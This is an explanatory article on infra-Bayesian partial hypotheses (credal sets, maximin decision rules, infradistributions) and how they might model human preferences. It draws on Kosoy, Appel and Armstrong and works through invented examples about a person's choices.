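# Infra-Bayesian hypotheses as partial models of human preferences

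## Why a model of someone's preferences may fit only part of the data

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, decision and learning that the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. Infra-Bayesianism also allows partial hypotheses, which are sets of probability distributions that constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open.

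Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian theory for learners in general. It is also attractive for the narrower problem of inferring what a person wants when any manageable model of that person fits only part of the evidence, such as her behaviour at the office but not on holiday. The general theory is well developed, but its application to human preferences so far consists of forum exchanges, one proposed protocol and some analogies from learning theory. Nobody seems to have published a complete infra-Bayesian method for inferring preferences.

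### Utilities, hypotheses and priors

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 0, a bus that arrives on time with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 7. A taxi that is always on time has an expected utility of 8 if paying the fare is equivalent to losing 2, so someone following the rule takes the taxi. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if following this rule.

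Value learning means inferring what a person wants from behaviour, statements or other evidence, so that a system can act on it. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act more or less effectively to get what they want, and infers the preferences that would make sense of their observed actions. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes two obstacles. The first is that different values can produce the same behaviour. A man who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. The second is that most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one.

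A Bayesian value learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the person and a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Hypotheses that predicted the observation well become more probable relative to the others.

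### A learner that becomes certain of the wrong model

In an invented example, Dana often chooses between a quick way and a thorough way of doing something. She takes the quick way nine times in ten at work, but only one time in ten at home, where she cooks and mends furniture for pleasure. A learner watching her starts with two equally probable hypotheses, neither of which depends on where she is. One is that she values speed and takes the quick way 80% of the time. The other is that she values thoroughness and takes the quick way 20% of the time.

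Each quick choice multiplies the odds on "speed" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each thorough choice divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts affects the odds. Suppose Dana makes 60 of her first 100 choices at work, then goes on leave and makes the next 40 at home, keeping her usual proportions of quick and thorough choices in each place.

| Choices so far | Quick | Thorough | Odds, speed to thoroughness |
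|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (30 at work, 20 at home) | 29 | 21 | 65,536 to 1 |
| 100 (60 at work, 40 at home) | 58 | 42 | about 4.3 billion to 1 |
| 120 (60 at work, 60 at home) | 60 | 60 | 1 to 1 |
| 140 (60 at work, 80 at home) | 62 | 78 | 1 to about 4.3 billion |

After a hundred choices, the learner is nearly certain of a false model. If it now chooses for Dana at home, and scores 1 whenever its pick matches what she would have picked, it expects an average score of 0.8 from the quick way but gets 0.1. During her leave it becomes nearly certain of the other model, which is also false, and it still holds that model when she returns to the office.

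Adding more hypotheses of the same kind does not help. If the learner considers every rule that applies one percentage everywhere, from 1% to 99%, then after a hundred choices it settles near 58%, which matches Dana's average but not her behaviour at work or at home. A hypothesis with one rule for work and another for home does help. With the right two percentages, it gives those hundred choices a probability roughly 7 × 10²⁰ times higher than "speed" does, enough to overcome a prior of one in a trillion. The learner had updated correctly, but its list of hypotheses lacked this one. The modeller of a real person, however, does not know which splits to add. Dana may have other rules for when she is tired, when her mother is visiting, or when she knows that somebody is watching.

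A learning problem is realizable when the truth is one of the learner's hypotheses. In an interview on the alignment podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that when the prior includes an exact description of the environment, theorems on the "merging of opinions" guarantee that the learner's predictions converge to what actually happens. When the prior doesn't include one, there are no such guarantees in general. Some exist for ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into a stable statistical pattern, but she thinks that is too strong an assumption for realistic cases. Dana's first hundred choices did follow a stable pattern, a steady mixture of work and home. In that case the learner converges to whichever hypothesis has the best average score for its predictions. This helps little if the learner has to act at home, because that hypothesis may predict poorly there. Dana's leave then ended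 the steady mixture, so even this weaker guarantee no longer applied.

Kosoy argues that computational limits prevent a learner from simply adding hypotheses until one of them is true. A learner has to be able to work with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner, while the world is more complicated than both. She describes Bayesian agents as holding, with probability one, the false belief that the world is computationally simple. Averaging many simple hypotheses does not solve this, because the average is still a single distribution with definite predictions about everything. A second problem is that the learner can be part of what it is trying to predict. This is especially serious when a value learner models a user who can see its guesses, because she may respond to a prediction by doing the opposite.

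### Partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, faced a related difficulty in his work on human preferences. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions. The agenda aims to produce a single utility function for one person at one time. It builds that function from much smaller pieces called "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons within the mental model the person was using when making them.

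*Simple and composite partial preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives everyday examples of partial preferences, such as that one painting is better than another or that being punched is unpleasant. He elicits them by describing a brief hypothetical situation and noting the reaction. Some questions draw out reasoning that involves several preferences instead of a single comparison. His example is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, at a 10% risk that all of them die.

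Armstrong needed behaviour-independent material of this sort because he and Sören Mindermann had already proved that behaviour alone cannot fix a person's preferences. His first formal definition came in March 2019, in *Partial preferences and models*. Describe every possible world by a long list of variables. Split them into a foreground y, the things the person is thinking about, and a background z, everything else. A partial preference then consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

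for every z in Z, the world (y⁺, z) is better than the world (y⁻, z).

Armstrong's example is deciding whether to walk or run home. How tired he is belongs to the foreground, while the GDP of Sweden and the distance to the Voyager 2 probe belong to the background. The background variables are irrelevant only while they stay in a reasonable range. If Voyager 2 were about to land on his head, it would affect his pace. The set Z of background values for which the comparison holds therefore depends on a person's expectations about what is normal, which Armstrong calls implicit, incomplete and often wrong. The comparison holds for every background in Z and is undefined outside it. This is where a partial preference most resembles a partial hypothesis, although Armstrong stated it without probabilities.

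By July, in *Toy model piece #1: Partial preferences revisited*, he had noticed that the definition could not express "the more people smile, the better", since that ranks three or more worlds in a row and the definition compares only two foreground values. He therefore moved to preorders. A preorder is a ranking that must be consistent along chains (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c) but may leave any number of pairs unranked. In well-behaved cases, the worlds form separate groups, with every world ranked against the others in its group but not against worlds in other groups.

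To get from there to a utility function, Armstrong centred each ranking on zero. Three worlds ranked from worst to best get −2, 0 and 2, and a world that the preference never mentions gets 0. A reader of the post pointed out a problem. Suppose one preference is about worlds where everybody has food and shelter (more social connection is better) and another is about living in extreme poverty (a country with a safety net is better). Each ranking averages zero, so the two groups of worlds come out equally good on average, though nobody had expressed that view. This happens because a utility function has to assign a number to every world, and the procedure used a default where the preferences gave no comparison.

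Armstrong's third attempt, *Toy model piece #4*, followed in September. It defines a partial preference as a rule that takes a world to a slightly worse counterpart, such as the same world with one fewer person. The rule makes sense starting from an idyllic village, today's Earth, or a civilisation spread across the stars. But the three have no common split into foreground and background, because a trillion people do not fit in a village. Utility differences are well defined between worlds linked by repeatedly applying the rule, but Armstrong reports that the obvious way of extending them to unlinked worlds fails once one combines several preferences. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he warned that gains in capability change an AI's model of the world, and that goals still defined in terms of the old model then go badly wrong.

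In comments on the agenda, Charlie Steiner liked it better than most value-learning proposals but still thought it was too much a list of hand-designed parts. He suspected that much of the difficulty lies in eliciting the preferences. To use a partial preference, a system needs both the comparison and the model the person had in mind, and it must translate both into its own terms. He doubted that training on prediction would supply this, because human values appear at a particular level of description, coarser than cells and finer than population statistics, and training that rewards only accurate prediction favors a finer one. One reader objected that brains also differ in how they encode the world, yet people learn the values of foreigners well enough. Steiner accepted that, as a result of such differences, people who agree on all the everyday cases can disagree widely on strange ones.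 He credits Armstrong with the idea that human preferences are under-defined to begin with.

De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful about filling gaps. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident about the cousin's views on scorpions in the bedroom because he can derive them from more basic values such as health. If Miriam gets a flu shot, a learner should infer that she values not having flu and apply that to situations that don't involve a vaccine. A learner that knew what Dana wants from her job and her evenings might have predicted both of her rules. This is a good reason not to treat every unobserved preference as unknowable, but it does not restore realizability, since the learner now needs correct hypotheses about the person's basic values and beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do for a smoker who wants cigarettes only because he thinks they are harmless.

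### Gaps in the model and gaps in the person

"Imprecise" can describe a model that is incomplete or preferences that are themselves underdefined. Dana has settled habits at home, but a learner that has only watched her at the office does not know them, so its model is incomplete even though her preferences are not. Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. He could follow all of these loyalties while Yugoslavia lasted, but they conflicted when it broke up. In 1985 there may have been no fact about which of them he would follow, in which case even a perfect model of him would have left that open.

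Philosophers have made much the same distinction about beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Isaac Levi distinguished beliefs that a person has failed to introspect or report exactly from beliefs that would be indeterminate even under perfect introspection. Peter Walley separately asked whether a formal model captures all of a person's dispositions to bet, and thought that most models capture only some.

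A gap in someone's preferences is also different from indifference. If Dana is indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise in one will make her prefer it, but if she cannot compare them, she may still be unable to after the rise.

A famous experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's shows that the line between the two kinds of imprecision can matter to the mathematics. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For somebody who maximises expected utility, the first choice requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Katie Steele's observation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that poor introspection cannot explain this. If the person had one exact probability function that she merely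 failed to report, her choices would still fit some function in the set of candidates, and none fits. (The urn is not a clean proof of indeterminate belief, since some economists think the subjects simply suspect a rigged bet.)

The same set of candidate utility functions can represent either an incomplete model of a person's complete preferences or preferences that are themselves incomplete. If the person's preferences are complete, one function in the set is right, and more evidence can shrink the set. If they have gaps, no single function need be right, and further questioning may create a preference the person didn't have before.

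### Where the idea came from

People used sets of probabilities long before infra-Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. Levi defended sets of probability functions from the 1970s on. He required the sets to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and held that declining to name a number can be a considered judgement that the evidence does not warrant one. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gathered the mathematics into a general theory of statistics and did much to make "imprecise probability" the usual name.

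Someone with a set of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing between options. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for one such rule, maximin expected utility, which scores each option by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set and picks the option with the highest score. They weakened the classical requirement that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference, keeping it only where the third option has a guaranteed value, and they added a preference for hedging. Anyone who satisfies their axioms behaves as if she had a convex set of probabilities and followed this rule. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for blue, while it is 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore picks red over blue and "blue or yellow" over "red or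 yellow", a combination that no single probability distribution can produce.

Kosoy and Appel came to this tradition from machine learning. Their opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, signed Diffractor and Vanessa, addresses misspecified priors and non-realizability in Bayesian reinforcement learning. It grew out of Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models". Kosoy told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was connecting it to reinforcement learning. She wanted a theory that could give provable guarantees for AI systems and handle agents that are part of the world they model, agents that reason about themselves, and puzzles in decision theory about being predicted. In listing these reasons, she mentioned human values only in passing, saying that an agent's inputs and outputs may not be enough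 to express them.

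## How an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is written down

The simplest infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Kosoy's example on AXRP is the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. For a draw from Ellsberg's urn, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the remainder. Uncertainty about which of these distributions is right is Knightian, meaning that it comes without probabilities. (The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about such uncertainty in 1921.)

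A closed set includes its boundary, which ensures that a lowest value exists. A convex set includes every average of two of its members, which can add distributions that the hypothesis was meant to exclude. Suppose a coin is heavily biased but nobody knows which way, so its probability of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. For a single toss, convexity adds the fair coin, since 1/2 is the average of 1/4 and 3/4. This addition does not affect the result if only the worst case matters, because the expected value under an average of two distributions lies between the expected values under each of them.

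Let f be a function that gives a number, such as a payoff, to each outcome. The lower expectation of f over a credal set C is the smallest expected value that any member gives:

E_C[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all μ in C.

With Kosoy's interval, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens has a lower expectation of 0.3. A bet that pays 1 if it doesn't has a lower expectation of 0.55, which comes from the upper end of the interval. The two add up to 0.85, although holding both bets guarantees a payoff of 1. Under a single probability distribution, they would add up to 1.

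*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) explains that linear programming can compute these minimums efficiently when there are finitely many outcomes, and that together they determine C. C consists of exactly those distributions whose expected value for every f is at least E_C[f]. A modeller can therefore write a hypothesis as a list of guarantees, such as "the bus is on time at least 70% of the time", without listing any distributions.

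### Choosing against Murphy

In the earlier choice between a bus and a taxi, being on time was worth 10 and the taxi fare cost 2. Now the traveller knows only that the probability of the bus being on time is between 0.7 and 0.95. The lower expectation is 7 for the bus and 8 for the taxi, which is always on time, so she takes the taxi under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule. If she used the midpoint, 0.825, she would expect 8.25 from the bus and take it instead.

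Here the credal set depends on the action. Write C(a) for the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows if the agent takes action a. The rule is then to choose

the action a for which the minimum of E_μ[f] over μ in C(a) is highest.

When the agent makes a series of choices, the hypothesis is a function that assigns a credal set C(π) to each policy π, rather than to each action. A policy specifies what to do given everything the agent has seen and done so far, and the outcomes are whole histories of actions and observations. One way to build this function starts with a set of environments, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation after any history. Running π in each environment produces one distribution over histories, and C(π) is the smallest credal set that contains all these distributions.

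Kosoy and Appel personify the minimum as Murphy, an adversary who knows the policy and picks the worst distribution in C(π). Murphy chooses only the distribution, so he cannot control which outcome is drawn from it. If every distribution in C(π) gives a plane crash a probability of one in ten million, he cannot make the crash more likely, and the agent can weigh it as an ordinary risk.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy's main reason for the rule is that it guarantees a minimum expected payoff. If the true distribution is anywhere in C(π), the agent's expected payoff is at least the lower expectation, because the lower expectation is the minimum over C(π). This holds even if the agent doesn't know which member is true. A comment in the discussion thread *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* likewise describes worst-case thinking as a mathematical reflection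 of wanting to prove lower bounds on expected utility. Whether such a bound justifies what the agent gives up for it depends on the decision.

### A rule for every second bit

Kosoy's standard example of a partial hypothesis is about an infinite sequence of bits. The hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no constraint on the odd-numbered bits. Its credal set contains every probability distribution in which each even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 1.

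The rule allows four sequences for the first four bits: 0000, 0010, 1000 and 1010. The set contains every distribution over these four. In some of these distributions the first and third bits are independent coin tosses, in some they always match, and in some the third bit is certain to be 1. Over the infinite sequence, the odd bits could record which computer programs eventually stop, which no algorithm can work out in general. Kosoy stresses that this is allowed, and that the learner does not try to put a prior on the odd bits because the attempt might fail.

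A Bayesian who wants to express ignorance of the odd bits has to choose a distribution for them. Two natural choices are to treat them as tosses of a fair coin, or as tosses of a single coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the value of several bets under each choice.

| The bet pays 1 if | Credal set (lower expectation) | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
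|---|---|---|---|
| bit 2 is 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bit 1 is 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bit 1 is 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bits 1 and 3 match | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 40 to 60 of the first 100 odd bits are 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The fair coin implies near-certainty about the total over a hundred bits, even though it seems to express ignorance about a single bit. The coin of unknown bias avoids that, but it implies that bits 1 and 3 probably match. No prior can reproduce the credal set's column, because under any single distribution the values of the bets on "bit 1 is 0" and "bit 1 is 1" add up to 1, whereas the credal set gives 0 for both.

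Every prior over the odd bits also predicts some sequences badly. One such sequence has, in each odd place, whichever bit is less likely under the prior given the bits before it. Someone who always guesses the likelier bit is then wrong about every odd bit, and the prior gives the first n odd bits a probability of at most 1 in 2ⁿ. The sequence still follows the rule about the even bits, so it belongs to the credal set.

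On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what would be lost by averaging over the set. He suggested a case in which the learner treats the free bits as 50-50 when in fact a third of them are 1s. Her answer was that the learner may then fail to learn even the regular bits. (She added that with infinitely many dimensions it is unclear what averaging over the set would mean.)

An invented case shows how this happens. A learner has two equally probable hypotheses:

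- A: the even bits are always 0, and the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin.
- B: each even bit is 0 with probability 0.97, and each odd bit is 1 with probability 1/3.

In reality the even bits are always 0 and a third of the odd bits are 1s. After 1,800 bits, 300 of the 900 odd bits have been 1s, and the odds are about 17 billion to 1 in favour of B. All 900 even bits the learner has seen were 0, yet it is practically certain that the next even bit has a 3% chance of being 1. Hypothesis A was right about the even bits, but the learner favours B because of the coin tosses added to make A complete.

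A modeller who knows something about the odd bits can use a smaller set. If the odd bits all come from one coin of unknown bias, the set contains the coin-tossing distribution for every bias and the averages of these distributions. Murphy then has to choose the bias at the start, so early tosses give evidence about later ones. In the larger set he can choose each odd bit separately, so earlier odd bits give no evidence about later ones.

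Guessing a free bit also shows why randomising can help. If the agent earns 1 for guessing bit 1 correctly, always guessing 0 and always guessing 1 both have a lower expectation of 0. Tossing a fair coin that Murphy cannot predict earns 0.5 in expectation whatever he does. According to the comment in *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, infra-Bayesian behaviour with access to such coins is the equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game against Murphy. Kosoy and Appel mostly work with policies that don't randomise, and treat any coin the agent tosses as part of the environment, since it may be biased or something else may be able to read it.

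### A model of food purchases that leaves art open

The same construction works for a model of a person. Suppose that each week Dana buys either vegetables or ready meals, and that she either buys a print for her wall or doesn't. A model fitted to her grocery receipts predicts vegetables with a probability of 0.8, and nobody has any data on the prints. (This example is invented too.)

There are four possible outcomes each week, and the hypothesis allows every distribution in which the two outcomes with vegetables have a total probability of 0.8. The probability of "vegetables and a print" can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and that of "ready meals and a print" anything from 0 to 0.2. The two vary independently, so the credal set is a rectangle. At its four corners, Dana never buys prints, always buys them, buys them only in vegetable weeks, or buys them only in ready-meal weeks. The hypothesis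 doesn't specify how often she buys art or whether her art purchases are related to her food. A Bayesian who added the assumption that she buys prints half the time, whatever she eats, would be left with the single point at the centre of the rectangle.

An assistant now orders for Dana in advance. It scores 1 if it gets the food right and another 1 if it gets the art right. Ordering vegetables has a lower expectation of 0.8, and ordering ready meals 0.2. The art choice adds 0 either way, because Murphy can always make the opposite choice the right one. The hypothesis therefore ranks the two food orders as a Bayesian model would, but leaves the two art options tied.

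Different payoffs can break the tie. Suppose a print she wants scores 1, an unwanted one scores −2, and ordering nothing scores 0. The lower expectation of ordering is then −2, so the assistant doesn't order. But if missing a print she wanted scored −2, an unwanted print scored −1, and getting it right scored 0, the assistant would order one every week. So when the hypothesis leaves art open, whether the assistant holds back depends on which mistake is worse.

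Unlike Armstrong's partial preferences, which judge one world better than another, this hypothesis is only a forecast of what Dana will buy.

### Infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. For an agent that updates its beliefs along the way, Kosoy and Appel needed a more general object, because updating each distribution in a credal set separately can make the agent abandon a plan that was best from the start. They therefore built their hypotheses from a-measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the version for finite problems, which they used to program a simple agent. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor of at least 0, and b is an offset of at least 0. It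 values a payoff function f at

λE_μ[f] + b.

The scale λ is the weight on the expected payoff under μ. The offset b is an amount that the agent gets regardless of f, and it tracks value on branches that observations have ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain conditions, and its lower expectation of f is the lowest value that any of them gives to f.

For example, suppose tomorrow will be either rainy or dry, and consider two a-measures. The first has λ = 1, b = 0 and a distribution that gives rain and dry weather probability 0.5 each. The second has λ = 0.6, b = 0.4 and a distribution that gives rain probability 1.

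| Payoff | Value under the first | Value under the second | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in any weather | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 in any weather | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if dry, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 if dry, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Halving the payoff for dry weather lowers the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 0.25. With a credal set, it would have halved to 0.2, because the minimum scales with the payoff. Here the smaller bet has a different worst case from the larger one.

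Adding a third a-measure with the same distribution and scale as the first but an offset of 0.1 would change nothing, because it gives every payoff function a value 0.1 higher than the first does and so is never the worst. Only the minimal points matter. These are the members that cannot be reached from another member by adding something that can only raise values. Kosoy and Appel add to every set all the a-measures that leave its lower expectations unchanged. Two sets that give the same lower expectations then become the same set, so each hypothesis is represented by exactly one set.

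A program can instead discard points that don't affect the lower expectation. Aryal and colleagues point out that a minimal point is also unnecessary if it is a weighted average of other minimal points, because an average is never below the smallest of the values averaged. Their program keeps only the extreme minimal points, much as one can store a polygon by its corners. For Dana's purchases, the four corners of the rectangle are enough to compute the lower expectation of any payoff.

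Normalization is the counterpart of requiring probabilities to sum to 1 in ordinary probability theory. It requires a payoff of 0 everywhere to have a lower expectation of 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere to have a lower expectation of 1, written E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. The first condition means that the offsets alone don't guarantee the agent a positive payoff, and the second fixes the scale. The two a-measures for the weather satisfy both conditions.

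A set that doesn't satisfy them can usually be repaired by subtracting E(0) from every value and dividing by E(1) − E(0). If E(0) is 0.2 and E(1) is 0.7, a policy's guaranteed value of 0.45 becomes (0.45 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation applies to every policy's value, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The repair fails only when E(0) equals E(1), which means Murphy can hold the agent to the same value whatever it does. The corresponding failure in ordinary probability theory is conditioning on an event of probability 0.

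Normalization also implies that an infradistribution with only one minimal point, (λμ, b), is an ordinary probability distribution. A payoff of 0 everywhere has value b, so b must be 0. A payoff of 1 everywhere has value λ + b, so λ must be 1. This leaves the distribution μ, and the lower expectation is the usual expected value. If there are several minimal points and all of them have λ = 1 and b = 0, the infradistribution is a credal set. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* likewise describes infradistributions as generalizing credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions.

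Kosoy and Appel also proved that lower expectations alone, without any mention of sets, are enough to describe an infradistribution. They must never fall when payoffs rise, must satisfy the two normalization equations and some continuity conditions, and must be concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two payoff functions has a guaranteed value at least as high as the same mixture of their separate guaranteed values. Probability distributions are the special case in which these two values are always equal. In Kosoy's interval example, an equal mixture of the bets for and against the event guarantees 0.5, while the average of their separate guaranteed values is only 0.425.

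### Weights and utilities

The members of a credal set or infradistribution have no weights. The set for Ellsberg's urn does not make 30 blue marbles more likely than 60, and listing extra distributions near one end of Kosoy's interval would not make that end more probable. In Aryal and colleagues' program, an ordinary mixture of hypotheses has weights, whereas a Knightian mixture is the union of the sets. A learner can still have a prior over whole hypotheses, each of which is a set.

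A credal set also doesn't contain a utility function. The agent's designer supplies the payoff function f separately, and Aryal and colleagues define it on entire histories, whereas standard reinforcement learning usually adds up a reward for each step. The worst member of the set depends on f, even when the hypothesis about Dana stays the same. When an unwanted print was the worse mistake, Murphy's best reply to an order was the corner where Dana never buys prints. When a missed print was the worse mistake, his best reply to ordering nothing was the corner where she always buys them. Infradistributions are a partial exception, because their offsets are amounts of payoff and, after an update, depend on the payoff function the agent used to calculate them.

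This division is convenient for most uses of the theory, since the designer knows what the agent is supposed to achieve, but a value learner doesn't know this. The receipts support a forecast that Dana will buy vegetables four weeks in five, but the penalties for buying a print she didn't want or failing to buy one she did had to come from another source, and those penalties determined whether the assistant bought her a print.

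## How partial hypotheses are combined

Two partial hypotheses can both be true if they constrain different things, whereas two complete hypotheses that assign different probabilities to the same event contradict each other, so a Bayesian can only weigh one against the other. A modeller with several partial hypotheses can keep every constraint, average the hypotheses, or assume only that at least one of them holds.

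In a hypothetical example, Dana has a drink every morning and every evening. Model 1 gives morning tea a probability of at least 0.8 and does not constrain the evening. Model 2 gives evening tea a probability of at most 0.3 and does not constrain the morning. Each model is a credal set of distributions over four kinds of day: tea at both times, only in the morning, only in the evening, or at neither time.

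### Intersection, mixture and union

The intersection contains every distribution that belongs to both sets. It suits a modeller who believes both models. It keeps both bounds, at least 0.8 in the morning and at most 0.3 in the evening.

The weighted mixture suits a modeller who thinks that only one of the models is reliable and can say how probable each is. She takes one distribution from each set, averages the two with those probabilities as weights, and does the same for every other pair. Aryal and colleagues write the result as

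w₁Ψ₁ + w₂Ψ₂ = {w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ : a₁ in Ψ₁, a₂ in Ψ₂},

where Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ are the hypotheses and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, Model 1 contributes at least half of 0.8 to the probability of morning tea and Model 2 may contribute nothing, so the bound falls to 0.4. In the evening, Model 1 may contribute half of 1 and Model 2 at most half of 0.3, so the limit rises to 0.65.

The union contains every distribution in either set, without weights. It suits a modeller who thinks one of the models is right but has no basis for assigning them probabilities. Murphy can then use whichever model is worse for the agent. Model 2 allows a morning probability of 0 and Model 1 allows an evening probability of 1, so neither bound holds for the union.

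This union is not convex. Model 1 allows tea at both times every day and Model 2 allows no tea at all, but an equal average of the two gives tea a probability of 0.5 at each time, which neither model allows. The modeller therefore uses the convex hull of the union, the smallest convex set that contains it. As with the biased coin earlier, the added distributions don't change any lower expectation.

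| Probability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Intersection | Equal mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea in the morning, lowest | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tea in the evening, highest | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Tea only in the morning, lowest | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea only in the evening, highest | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Both models limit how often Dana can have tea only in the evening, so even their union rules out anything above the looser of the two limits.

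For any payoff function f, the lower expectation under the union is the smaller of the two models' lower expectations, and under the mixture it is their weighted average. The intersection is more complicated because the two models can support a conclusion that neither supports alone. For credal sets, Kosoy and Appel's formula amounts to dividing f into two parts, g₁ and g₂, whose sum never exceeds f. Each model then guarantees one part:

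E[f] = the highest value of E₁[g₁] + E₂[g₂] over all such g₁ and g₂.

A bet that pays 1 on days when Dana has tea only in the morning never pays less than a package that pays 1 for morning tea, pays another 1 for no evening tea, and costs 1. The morning part is worth at least 0.8 under Model 1 and the evening part is worth at least 0.7 under Model 2, so the bet is worth at least 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

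In the worst case, Dana has evening tea only on days when she also had it in the morning. The intersection allows this because neither model relates the two drinks. If the limit of 0.3 holds whatever she drank in the morning, the guarantee rises to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Kosoy and Appel's free product joins beliefs about separate things but leaves the relation between them open, as the intersection does here. Their direct product applies the evening limit after every possible morning.

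The intersection's guarantee requires both models to be true, while the union's requires only one. The mixture's guarantee holds on average, weighted by the probability that each model is right, and it can fail even when one of them is. For example, if Dana has tea at both times every day, Model 1 is true, but the equal mixture limits the probability of evening tea to 0.65.

A union is in effect a mixture whose weights are completely unknown. Kosoy and Appel also allow partly known weights, which are specified by a credal set. If the weight on Model 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, the morning bound is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the evening limit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Aryal and colleagues' program lets the user nest the operations, for instance by taking the union of two rival models of Dana's mornings and then mixing the result with a third model.

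### When the models contradict each other

Suppose Model 3 gives tea in the morning a probability of at most 0.6. No distribution satisfies both Model 1 and Model 3, so their intersection is empty. An empty set has no worst member and therefore no lower expectation, so it is not a hypothesis. The mixture and the union still exist. An equal mixture puts the probability of morning tea between 0.4 and 0.8. The convex hull of the union allows any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.7, which both models exclude.

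An empty intersection means that at least one model is false, but doesn't show which. Checking the models in pairs can miss contradictions. Suppose that, under Model 4, Dana makes the same choice, tea or no tea, at both times on at least 60% of days. This is compatible with Model 1, since she might always have tea, and with Model 2, since she might never have it. But Models 1 and 2 together imply that she has tea only in the morning on at least half of all days, so her choices match on at most half of them, which contradicts Model 4.

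The intersection of two infradistributions can also fail to be an infradistribution even when it isn't empty. If every a-measure that the two hypotheses share has a positive offset, a payoff of 0 everywhere gets a value above 0, which violates normalization.

A value learner needs the intersection when it has reliable models of different parts of a person's life. In the example of Dana's quick and thorough choices, one partial hypothesis could contain only her rule for work and another only her rule for home. Their intersection is the two-rule hypothesis that was missing from the learner's list, and it still leaves unspecified what she does when her mother visits.

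But having both rules in its prior does not give the learner this intersection. A prior weights each hypothesis and so produces a mixture, which would weaken both rules just as it weakened the bounds on tea. Somebody has to add the intersection as a separate hypothesis. Ten partial models have 1,023 possible intersections, counting each model alone.

### Refinement

Refining a hypothesis adds constraints, so the refined credal set lies inside the original. The intersection of Models 1 and 2 refines both. A complete Bayesian hypothesis is a maximal refinement because its credal set contains a single probability distribution and can't be narrowed further.

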